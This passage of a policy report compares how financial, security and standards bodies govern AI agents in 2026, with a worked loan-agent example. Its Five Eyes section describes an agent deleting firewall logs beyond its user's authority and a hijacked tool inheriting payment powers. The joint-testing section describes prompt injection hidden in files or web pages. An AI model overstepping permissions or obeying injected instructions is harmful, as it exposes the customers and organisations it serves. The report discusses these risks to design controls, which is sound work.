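The FSB called its proposals a "menu" of sound practices. In the draft, it says it does not intend to create an international standard or prescribe one approach, and warns that following the practices does not excuse a firm from local law. But it strongly encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them. DIGIT reports that the final text remains non-binding.

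Lawyers expect the practices to matter anyway. The law firm Linklaters thinks financial firms may treat them as a baseline, and supervisors may come to use them to judge how well firms meet existing duties, such as those on operational resilience. Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), also considers them likely to influence supervisors, and advises financial firms to compare their own controls with the FSB's, keep a central inventory of AI and manage suppliers more closely.

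The law firms' prediction is plausible, although they have a commercial interest in telling clients that a new document matters. Many financial rules require "reasonable steps" or "sound" management without defining those terms for agents. An examiner who finds that a bank has no approval triggers can now point to advice that the examiner's own agency helped write. The bank could reply that its payments are small and reversible, and the FSB's emphasis on proportionality would support it, but a bank that had never considered whether it needed triggers would be in a weaker position.

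The practices are also limited to how a bank uses AI, so they do not tell a developer how to contain a model during a test. Orrick (2026), another law firm, noted that the FSB did not develop the draft to address the risks of frontier models, though some of the practices would help firms respond to those risks.

### The securities regulators' toolkit

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit is meant for the regulators who supervise brokers, fund managers and exchanges, whereas the FSB addresses the firms themselves. According to GFMA's letter, IOSCO focuses on firms' emerging practices in governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting.

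For a fund manager whose agent places trades, those subjects could mean keeping records of each order and telling investors honestly what the agent does. A bank that also sells investments might have to satisfy both its banking supervisor and its securities regulator about the same agent. GFMA therefore asked the FSB to coordinate with IOSCO, so that one set of records might satisfy both regulators.

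### What adoption by supervisors would look like

Similar wording in a national document is not enough to show that a supervisor has adopted the FSB's practices. The FSB's draft builds on earlier papers from authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada, so some of the similarity predates the draft. MAS issued its AI guidelines on 7 October, eight days before the FSB's final text, and a MAS official led the FSB's work, so the FSB may well have taken ideas from Singapore rather than the reverse.

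It is also uncertain whether the United States drew on the FSB's report. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has produced a framework for examiners that sorts agents into risk tiers and covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. Examiners can use it to assess agents even though the US guidance on model risk excludes them. But both terms for human control are much older than the FSB's report, so their presence in the framework does not show that the OCC took them from it.

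If a supervisor changed its position after October 2026 and cited the FSB as a reason, that would be better evidence. A bank regulator might add approval triggers to its examination manual, ask banks to show them, and record their absence as a weakness. The evidence would be stronger still if an authority penalised a bank under an existing duty and used the FSB's practices to explain what the bank should have done. Examiners' findings are usually confidential, so the public might first see the change in speeches or in the questionnaires supervisors send to banks.

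The FSB could also ask its members which practices they have put into their rules. It has said it will follow developments in AI and update the practices, but that is different from monitoring whether anyone applies them.

By early December, the clearest signs of a response were efforts to publicize the practices. The Bank of Japan, for example, posted a notice of the final report on its website, which alerts Japanese banks to the practices but does not require them to do anything. Seven weeks is too short for most supervisors to revise their rules, so the lack of firmer evidence is not yet a good indication of whether they will.

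## Joint security guidance, technical standards and treaties

The FSB's practices apply only to financial firms. For everyone else, the most detailed joint government advice on agents comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They published it on 1 May 2026, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026).

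Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026): CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from the US, and the national cyber security centres of the other four countries. Australia's centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate. The guidance defines agentic systems to include those with a single agent, so it covers the boiler agent.

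### What the Five Eyes agencies ask of deployers

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying the task or dropping it may be safer.

Read strictly, this advice would rule out much of what companies already do with agents. The recruitment agent handles sensitive data, and even the boiler agent has a customer's address and a stored card. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. In their conclusion, they give milder advice, telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. A company could reasonably treat the stricter wording as a starting point, but an auditor might not accept that reading.

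Much of the guidance is about permissions. In one example, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. In another example, an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not.

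The table applies the main recommendations for organisations that run agents to the boiler agent.

| Control | What the agencies recommend | What it could mean for the boiler agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The minimum access for the task, with short-lived credentials for high-impact actions | It can charge one customer's card for one order |
| Verified identity | A check of the agent's identity and authority at every request, not only at start-up | The payment system rejects software that uses an expired or copied key |
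| Logging | Records of tool calls, decisions and changes of permission, which the agent cannot alter | Staff can find the listing that led to the wrong fan |
| Human approval | A person's consent before high-impact actions | An employee approves any deletion of customer records |
| Gradual rollout | Limited access at first, then more or less depending on results | The agent only compares fans until its error rate is known |

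The designer or operator, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest classifying actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether they can be reversed. Their examples of actions that need approval are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They set no threshold for payments, so the home-repair company still has to decide whether buying a £150 fan needs approval.

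The agencies would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they also want a person's approval. Approval by several agents may be a weak check if they all run on the same model, because they could all make the same mistake, such as misreading a part number.

Logging is also difficult because, as the agencies acknowledge, agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and badly structured. The agencies recommend storage methods that keep the critical information, but do not say how long to keep it.

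The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, about 60 of them mainly for vendors and operators, and doesn't rank them by priority. A large bank could work through the guidance, but a company with ten employees would struggle. The first two rows of the table would be a sensible place to start, because they limit the damage even when nobody is watching.

The guidance carries no penalties. Australia has promoted it most visibly. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review it, and in August the agency linked it to the Australian gym booking in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that the agent could not undo the removal. The user had asked only for a class, so limiting what the agent could change would have helped more than warning the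 user.

### Standards in the United States, Europe and ISO/IEC

A technical standard describes how to build, manage or test something in enough detail that different companies can do it the same way. The American, European and international bodies that write AI standards are at different stages, and a company would prove different things by following each body's documents.

In the US, NIST launched its agent programme in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work on industry-written standards, open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and research into agents' identity and security. NIST promised voluntary guidelines to inform the industry's standards, so the Initiative itself contains nothing for companies to comply with. It also has a commercial purpose, which NIST describes as cementing US dominance in the technology.

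NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in NIST's series on agent identity, followed in October. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce the harm. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

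The US government's vocabulary has meanwhile diverged from that of other governments. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a cable extended President Trump's change of terminology to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language. CISA and the NSA had signed guidance on "agentic AI" in May. Five months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) instead used the term "SI agents", short for "super intelligence agents". Its definition covers systems that act autonomously towards a specified goal, which would include the boiler agent. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

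In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards to support the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Separate drafts cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity. The draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. None of the drafts has a separate category for agents, so an AI recruitment agent would follow the same standards as a simple program that scores CVs.

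A draft standard has no legal effect under the Act until the national standards bodies approve it and the European Commission then publishes its reference in the Official Journal. After publication, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption would not apply to the boiler agent, which is not high-risk, and it would not prove that a deployer had chosen sensible permissions.

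Like the Act, the standards don't treat agents as a separate category. This helps to keep them from becoming outdated and prevents anyone from avoiding them by disputing the definition of an agent. But a provider may still be unable to tell from the standards whether a person must approve each rejection email. That depends on how precisely the oversight standard describes systems that take actions. If it only required oversight to be "effective", the provider would know no more than it does from the Act.

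A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the main international work on technical standards. Its 2022 terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. This definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, so it does little to identify the systems that worry regulators now.

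ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more useful to a deployer. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An independent auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate shows that the home-repair company has a process for managing its agents, but not that the boiler agent buys the right fan. A standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in draft by 2025 and could eventually specify in more detail what an agent's records should contain.

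| Work | Stage | What following it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent Initiative | Guidelines and research under way | Nothing formal yet |
| NIST's classification of attacks | Draft, with comments open until 18 December 2026 | Only that a company uses the same terms |
| European harmonised standards | Drafts | Once cited, a presumption that a high-risk system meets the requirements covered |
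| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, with certification available | That an organisation has a system for managing AI |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | In draft by 2025 | How an AI system records events, once the standard is final |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can impress customers in both Singapore and Paris, but it does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies drafted their own quality management standard partly because the international one covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act addresses whether a particular product is safe for people. A company selling a high-risk agent in both places may therefore need two sets of evidence.

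### How voluntary standards become binding

Legislators can attach legal consequences to a standard without making it mandatory. Under the EU's presumption of compliance, a provider that doesn't follow the harmonised standards must prove compliance another way. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that discover a violation through internal review, if they substantially follow NIST's voluntary risk management framework for generative AI or a comparable one.

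A contract can make standards and guidance binding. For example, the home-repair company could require the software firm behind its boiler agent to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follow the Five Eyes advice on credentials and logs. If the firm then gave every copy of the agent the same permanent password, the company could claim compensation or end the contract. The firm might also have breached the GDPR's general duty to keep personal data secure, but the company wouldn't have to prove that. Its claim would be easier to prove if the contract named specific controls, since a promise to "follow the guidance" could mean any of those 100 practices.

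Governments can also make standards binding through their own contracts. The US Defense Department requires many of its contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171, a security standard for sensitive government data, and to pass the requirement on to many of their subcontractors. A small engineering firm may therefore have to follow the standard even though Congress never applied it to the firm. If governments included agent controls in contracts in this way, the controls would spread fastest among companies that sell to the state and hardly at all among online shops.

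The guidance could also take effect through the courts, though less predictably. If an agent with excessive permissions leaks customers' data, a claimant could cite the Five Eyes guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The company could reply that the guidance is general, or that its own controls were just as good. A judge would not have to follow the guidance, but the company would find it hard to call the leak unforeseeable because six national agencies had warned about the risk.

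National advice can also become a standard. The UK published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, another European standards body, developed it into a baseline security standard for AI systems. The Five Eyes agencies now list both documents as further reading. Through such a standard, a German buyer can include British recommendations in a contract without any agreement between the two governments.

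### Joint testing of agents

A standard is of limited use if two laboratories testing the same agent get different results. Government AI institutes have worked on this problem through a network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

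Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that nine of the members tested agents together. The US was not among them, although the testers used software from its institute. The aim was more to learn how to test agents than to rank models.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or requests that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way, such as sending information when two contacts had the same name. People judged each attempt, including the steps the agent took, and two other AI models judged the same attempts separately.

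| Measure | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks handled safely, as an agent | About 46% | About 23% |
| Range across languages | 33–57% | 14–35% |
| Disagreement with human judges, as an AI judge | 15–36% | 23–41% |

The models in the last row are a different pair from the two that acted as agents. The pass rates are a poor guide to the much stronger agents of late 2026. The measurement problems are more lasting, and the disagreement between judges may be the most serious. If an AI judge and a person disagree on a quarter of the tasks, replacing one with the other could change an agent's score by up to 25 percentage points, even if the agent stayed the same. In one case the AI judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

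People also sometimes could not agree with each other on whether a task was malicious, or whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two countries with different privacy laws might give different answers and both be right, so some differences in scores would reflect national policy.

A good safety score can also reflect incompetence. Canada's institute found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Its testers suspected that the models were worse at following the Farsi instructions and operating the translated tools. If so, the agents would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, and the earlier score would mislead a regulator who had relied on it to approve them.

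The test also used only 156 tasks, and the testers ran each combination of model and language only once. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of real requests, which they were not, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46% by about eight percentage points either way. Most of the differences between neighbouring languages are therefore too small to interpret.

The UK led the other part, which tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from two existing test sets. The testers varied settings such as the randomness of the models' answers, the tools available and the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop. The choice of test set affected success more than any of these settings. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) produced almost no extra successes.

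More randomness did reduce one model's success rate, but the detailed results and the summary of findings list different models as the one affected, which shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Faults in the test environment also caused failures. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of the 10 attempts at it to fail. Anyone who saw only the final score would have attributed those failures to the agent.

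To compare results across borders, institutes would have to share their tasks, tools, settings and scoring rules, and read the records of what each agent did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller follow-up exercise with South Korea, which tested whether agents could complete common office and customer service tasks without leaking data.

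In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but it allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out the most each can do. It leaves out tests of agents because they raise further questions about reliability, supporting software and isolation. The network's members planned to give particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

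Better methods will not oblige any country to accept another's results, and the guide contains no commitment to do so. The network's members also do not all want the same things from it. In February, NIST (2026) said the US institute would use the discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

### What governments have signed

The only treaty among these texts is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU ratified it in May 2026.

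The convention covers agents without mentioning them, because its definition of an AI system closely resembles the AI Act's. Countries that join must have measures for transparency, oversight, accountability and the management of risks to human rights, and must give people a way to complain. The convention has no rules on agents' permissions, their identity or approval before they act.

It also affects companies only indirectly. The main duties apply to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, such as a contractor whose agent decides benefit claims. For other businesses, each country can apply those duties or choose different measures that serve the same purpose. The EU intends to meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act and its other existing laws, so ratification added no new duties for the home-repair company in France.

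The UK, the US, Canada, Japan and Switzerland are among the other signatories. Signing signals support, but the convention binds a country only after that country ratifies it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Neither China nor Singapore took part in the negotiations.

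More countries have endorsed the declarations from AI summits, but these impose fewer legal obligations. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the US and the UK declined to sign the final statement. A year later in New Delhi, both endorsed a declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries and international organisations. It promotes wider access to AI, economic growth and trustworthy systems, and refers to voluntary projects such as a shared collection of testing tools and good practices, but it sets no requirements for agents. Support is broad partly because the declaration requires so little, since a government can endorse trustworthy AI without deciding whether an agent may spend a customer's money.

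The G20 leaders' latest declaration, issued in Johannesburg in November 2025, also supports safe and trustworthy AI without setting rules for agents. The US did not attend that summit. G20 finance ministers have since received more specific advice in the Financial Stability Board's practices, but the leaders' next summit, hosted by the US, was not due until mid-December 2026.

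## Where the rules agree and where they differ

The table compares nine regimes on the same six questions, as they stood on 6 December 2026.

| Regime | Does it define an agent? | Who answers for the agent? | When must a person approve? | What must the company log or disclose? | Is it binding? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but its definition of an AI system covers agents | Providers and deployers, each with their own duties | No general rule; high-risk systems need human oversight from December 2027 | That people are dealing with AI; high-risk logs for at least six months from December 2027 | Yes | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
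| UK consumer and data protection law | No | The business that uses the agent, or the supplier of a personal agent | No general rule; people can ask for human intervention after significant automated decisions | Significant automated decisions | Yes, but the regulators' guidance is not | 10% of turnover (consumer law); £17.5 million or 4% (data protection) |
| UK financial rules | No | The firm and its senior managers | The firm decides | Evidence that it understands the agent's autonomy, risks and controls | The rules are; the FCA's guidance on AI is not | No fixed limit |
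| Singapore's framework for agents | By common features | The organisation that deploys it | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions (advice) | The agent's actions and the use of AI (advice) | No | None of its own |
| Singapore's guidelines for financial firms | They explicitly include agents | The board and senior managers | The firm decides according to risk | An inventory of AI uses | No, but supervisors use them | None of their own |
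| China | Yes, in a policy document | Providers at fault, among others | No official list of decisions | Labels on AI-generated content; traceable actions as a policy goal | The policy is not; AI, data and device rules are | CNY 100,000 (AI rules); CNY 50 million or 5% of turnover (data protection) |
| United States | Only "electronic agents", in contract law | The people and companies behind it | No general rule | Reasons for refusing credit; some automated decisions in California and Colorado from January 2027 | State and federal laws are; NIST's work is not | Varies by law |
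| Financial Stability Board | In broad terms | The firm, through named managers | At triggers the firm sets according to risk | Each agent's identity and actions | No | None |
| Five Eyes security guidance | Yes, including single agents | The organisation that runs it | Before high-impact actions | Tool calls, decisions and changes of permission | No | None |

The regimes agree most about responsibility, and none accepts an agent's autonomy as an excuse. No single US law settles who is responsible, but the law firm Baker McKenzie finds that the people and companies behind an agent are generally accountable for it. Its evidence includes California's AB 316 and a June 2026 executive order that directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use agents for harmful purposes.

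The rules agree less on which company should be responsible. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* describes a clear trend across jurisdictions towards holding the deployer primarily liable. That fits the UK regulators' position. But the EU AI Act puts more duties on providers of high-risk systems than on deployers, and the draft SAFE AI Act in the US would make developers liable for some harm.

### One loan agent in four cities

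Suppose a bank has a licensed subsidiary in each of Frankfurt, London, Singapore and New York, and all four use the same AI agent to reschedule customers' loan repayments. A customer who expects to miss a payment messages the agent. The agent reads the account, asks about income, proposes a new schedule and, if the customer accepts, updates the loan.

A new repayment schedule can both help and harm the same household. Spreading a £3,000 boiler loan at 10% interest over five years instead of three cuts the monthly payment from about £97 to £64 but adds about £340 in interest. The household may be grateful at first and notice the extra cost only years later, so the bank cannot rely on complaints to find bad changes.

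Banks have good reason to want such an agent because they can increasingly predict which borrowers will have trouble repaying. 葉 reports that the FSB's final text includes the example of a regional bank whose machine learning identified more than 95% of its bad loans to small businesses at least three months early. That figure means less without the number of healthy businesses the system also flagged. An agent acting on such warnings could push people into longer loans they did not need.

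One set of controls should be acceptable in all four cities:

- software outside the model lets the agent move dates and change instalments within a set range, but not raise the interest rate or send money;
- the agent has its own identity, so that nobody can mistake its changes for an employee's;
- the log records what the agent read, which tools it used, what the customer accepted and what the old schedule was, so that staff can restore it;
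- staff test the agent before launch and again whenever the supplier changes the model;
- a named manager answers for the agent and can stop it;
- customers can reach a person who has the authority to reverse a change.

The bank could keep the details in a single inventory. The FSB's June draft describes banks that already list each agent's tools and guardrails. Some of these banks "certify" an agent for use within defined limits and then reuse it for several purposes. The bank could use the same certificate for its loan agent in each city and attach a local page.

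| City | What the local page would have to cover |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Telling customers they are dealing with AI; the GDPR's rules on automated decisions; DORA's rules on suppliers and changes to technology; possibly the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| London | Good outcomes under the Consumer Duty; forbearance for customers in arrears; a senior manager's reasonable steps; safeguards for automated decisions; a process for data protection complaints |
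| Singapore | The MAS guidelines on AI risk, whose first parts take effect in October 2027; data protection law, which has no general right to human review of automated decisions |
| New York | Reasons for some unfavourable changes to credit; state cybersecurity rules for firms that the state licenses; the federal E-Sign Act, since New York never adopted UETA |

In Frankfurt, the bank has to decide whether its agent evaluates creditworthiness, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. Moving a payment by one week probably does not count, but working out whether a household can afford smaller instalments over five years may well. In that case, the bank would also need a fundamental rights assessment.

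In London, a new right to complain under the Data (Use and Access) Act took effect on 19 June 2026, according to GLACIS, a company that sells AI compliance products. The bank must acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days. Large UK banks also have to consider the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite". The statement defines models broadly enough to include qualitative outputs, so it could cover parts of the loan agent that the US model guidance excludes.

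US federal law generally requires a lender to explain an unfavourable change to someone's credit terms, but not when the lender acts because the account is in default. Many of the customers who most need a new repayment schedule could therefore fall outside the rule.

The bank cannot always solve the problem by applying the strictest rule everywhere. New York's cybersecurity regulation requires licensed firms to keep, for five years, records detailed enough to reconstruct material financial transactions, compared with six months for logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act. But if the bank kept every conversation in Frankfurt for five years, it might breach the GDPR, which forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. It would have to separate the record of the loan change from what the customer said about a divorce or an illness, and delete those personal details sooner.

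### How strict an approval trigger should be

All four subsidiaries could use an approval trigger, and no regulator in the four cities would object, but choosing the trigger is harder. The figures below are invented and are based on an agent that makes 10,000 changes a month and an employee who needs six minutes to review each one.

| When an employee must approve | Share of changes | Changes for staff to review | Staff time per month |
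|---|---|---|---|
| The change adds more than £500 in interest | 4% | 400 | 40 hours |
| The change adds more than £100 in interest | 20% | 2,000 | 200 hours |
| Always | 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 hours |

The household with the boiler loan would pay £340 more, so an employee would see its case under the £100 trigger but not under the £500 one. Both triggers are "risk-based", so a bank could use the £100 trigger in Singapore and the £500 trigger in London and truthfully tell both supervisors that a person approves the riskiest changes.

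Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 changes are mistakes, that the £500 trigger sends 50 of them to staff, and that the £100 trigger sends 80. If staff recognise every mistake they see, the £500 trigger takes 48 minutes of staff time per mistake found. The £100 trigger catches 30 more mistakes but takes another 160 hours, or more than five hours for each extra mistake. That extra time may be justified when a mistake could make a household lose its home, but not when it moves a payment by a day. None of the regimes specifies how much staff time a bank should use to prevent a given loss to a customer.

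Even the lower trigger misses 20 mistakes, and approving everything would take nearly seven full-time employees. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* relates the FSB's recommendations on oversight to these limits of human review. The FSB's draft suggests "AI in the loop", meaning AI that helps people supervise other AI, for example by sending them alerts. Others use the same phrase for AI that helps an employee make a decision. Two banks could therefore both report having AI in the loop when only one uses it to check an agent.

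### Shared definitions

Official descriptions of agents now have the same core, which is the best evidence that definitions are converging. The European Commission sees broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment. The FSB's June draft defined agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Mohanty quotes a September 2025 version of Vietnam's AI law that defines agents as highly autonomous systems able to break complex goals into smaller tasks and carry them out. China, Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies use similar ideas. The loan agent would be an agent under all these descriptions.

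The definitions differ in their details and legal effect, which is evidence against convergence. The Commission and the UK's DRCF sometimes reserve "agentic AI" for several agents working together, while Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies also use it for a single agent. China's definition includes memory. US federal agencies have begun to write "SI agents" instead of "AI agents".

These differences in wording matter mainly because the rules also cover different systems. Singapore's guidelines for financial firms include the loan agent, the US guidance on model risk excludes it, and the EU AI Act covers it without using the word "agent". The legal categories have not become more alike since January 2026, although the descriptions of agents have.

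### Shared controls

The rules converge most on controls. Within ten months, the FSB and authorities in Singapore, China and the Five Eyes countries all recommended limited permissions, a distinct identity for each agent, traceable actions and some form of human authorisation. The FSB's October text goes further in this direction than its June draft. Engineers can implement much of this advice, because a requirement such as "no access to any account except the customer's" means the same in Frankfurt and Singapore.

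The agreement extends beyond agents. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, the US and China all use risk tiers as a core tool of AI regulation. Using tiers is weaker evidence of agreement than sharing permissions, because two countries can each have a "high-risk" tier and put different systems in it.

Regulators still disagree about disclosure. The EU requires that people be told they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. Under the FSB's draft, a financial firm can be appropriately transparent without always telling customers that it uses AI, although it may tell them where AI could materially influence a decision about them. A bank that followed only the FSB's advice could therefore break EU law.

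Governments may disagree more fundamentally about identity. *AI Identity* (2026), a comparison of five jurisdictions, argues that harmonisation will not work because governments disagree about which problem identity rules should solve. China, for example, attributes outputs and registers services, while Singapore's cyber security agency treats false identities as a threat to agents. The paper also warns that an agent meeting the EU's transparency requirements may still violate China's labelling rules. That is true, but a provider can usually comply with both by adding both sets of labels, although this takes more work.

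Approval triggers fail the test because they are not detailed enough for an engineer to implement. The engineer building the loan agent knows that some changes need a person's consent, but has to ask the bank's risk managers whether the limit is £100 or £500. Such limits could also vary with the size of the bank. *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants regulators to scale back requirements for smaller institutions. But a small bank's customers may lose just as much from a bad schedule as a large bank's.

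### Similar legal force

No regime accepts an agent's autonomy as an excuse, which is the best evidence for convergence here. Some regimes have also moved towards each other. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. Singapore, which began with voluntary advice, is studying stronger safeguards, and China has added checks on agents to a compulsory licence for phones.

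The consequences of a breach still differ greatly. Under the EU AI Act, a bank with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover, if it broke a deployer's duties for a high-risk system after December 2027. Its Singapore subsidiary would not be fined just for ignoring the MAS guidelines.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* attributes much of the difference between EU and US rules to timing. The EU checks a product before it goes on sale, while US authorities usually act on conduct afterwards. The paper also describes a coherent EU regime across 27 countries and US rules scattered among 50 state legislatures and several federal agencies, with no official account of how they fit together. This is a fair description of general AI law but less accurate for banks, because US examiners can object to the loan agent before anyone complains.

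The effect of binding rules also depends on how regulators enforce them. GLACIS quotes the FCA as promising to intervene over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". If the FCA keeps to that, a London bank that found its 100 mistakes and compensated the customers might face little more than a conversation with its supervisor. A Singapore bank that did the same might be treated in much the same way, even though the texts differ. Legal force is therefore converging among bank supervisors, who can use advice to judge whether banks have met existing duties, but not much outside finance.

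### Mutual recognition

Governments recognise parts of each other's law, though not specifically for agents. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision that the UK protects personal data adequately, even though the UK Parliament had already voted to loosen the country's rules on automated decisions. The bank can therefore send loan data from Frankfurt to London without the extra safeguards that EU law requires for transfers to many other countries. This is the best precedent for recognising another country's AI rules, because the EU accepted UK law even though it differs from its own. But the decision covers only data transfers, so it would not exempt the loan agent from a German assessment.

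The AI Act allows the EU to authorise testing bodies from countries with which it has an agreement, but no such agreement for AI had emerged by early December. An agreement would make little difference to the loan agent, because the Act generally lets providers of credit systems assess their own products.

A more practical option is for a provider that assesses its own agent to include a test report from an accredited Singapore firm in the documents it prepares for the AI Act. A German authority could read the report but would not have to accept it, because the presumption of compliance comes from harmonised standards, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

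Supervisors are also building common tools. The FSB's draft describes one, Project Noor, which authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia are developing so that supervisors can check how transparent and robust a bank's AI model is. If UK and Hong Kong supervisors used the same test on the same agent, each could more easily trust the other's result. Neither has agreed to do this, so the work is still only preparation for convergence.

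### Why the wording is so similar

The Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026, and China's agencies published theirs on 8 May. Both groups recommend limiting agents' permissions and keeping a record of what agents do. They probably reached similar advice independently because they faced the same problem of stopping software with a password from doing more than its owner wants. A week is too short for one government to have copied the other's policy, and these governments are rivals in cyber security.

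Engineers answered that problem in the 1970s, long before agents, with the rule of least privilege. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, applied the phrase "least agency" to agents in December 2025, before the FSB did, although 葉 presents the idea as originating with the FSB. The FSB therefore helped spread an engineering idea among financial regulators.

Shared forums explain more of the similarity in finance. In its section on testing AI's performance, the FSB's draft cites authorities in the UK, the euro area, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the United States. Those authorities can then cite the FSB when they revise their own rules, and after a few rounds it may become impossible to tell where a recommendation began. The OECD has a similar role outside finance. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports earlier research that found a fragmented global system with the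 OECD as the anchor for common norms. It also finds that the EU, the US and China are moving closer on safety and transparency through different legal techniques.

Large suppliers also influence practice by building the same features for every customer. Mohanty credits the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect agents to tools, with standardising how permissions and authentication work. If the protocol handles logins the same way in London and New York, a bank's controls in the two cities will look alike even if the regulators don't coordinate.

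One jurisdiction's expectations can reach others through shared suppliers. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. If one of them runs a safety test because of the code, the test also covers the model that the New York subsidiary uses. It does not cover the instructions and tools that the bank adds, and AAIF points out that these remain the responsibility of companies other than the supplier.

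This influence disadvantages smaller companies. A startup founder told Mohanty that small deployers had no forum where they could help develop norms. A common protocol may suit a bank with 10,000 loan changes a month better than a repair company with ten employees.

Regulators agree on permissions and logs mostly because they face the same problems. Shared forums are a better explanation for why so many financial authorities now talk about risk-based triggers. There is little evidence that national regulators copied one another directly.

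### The case for closer alignment

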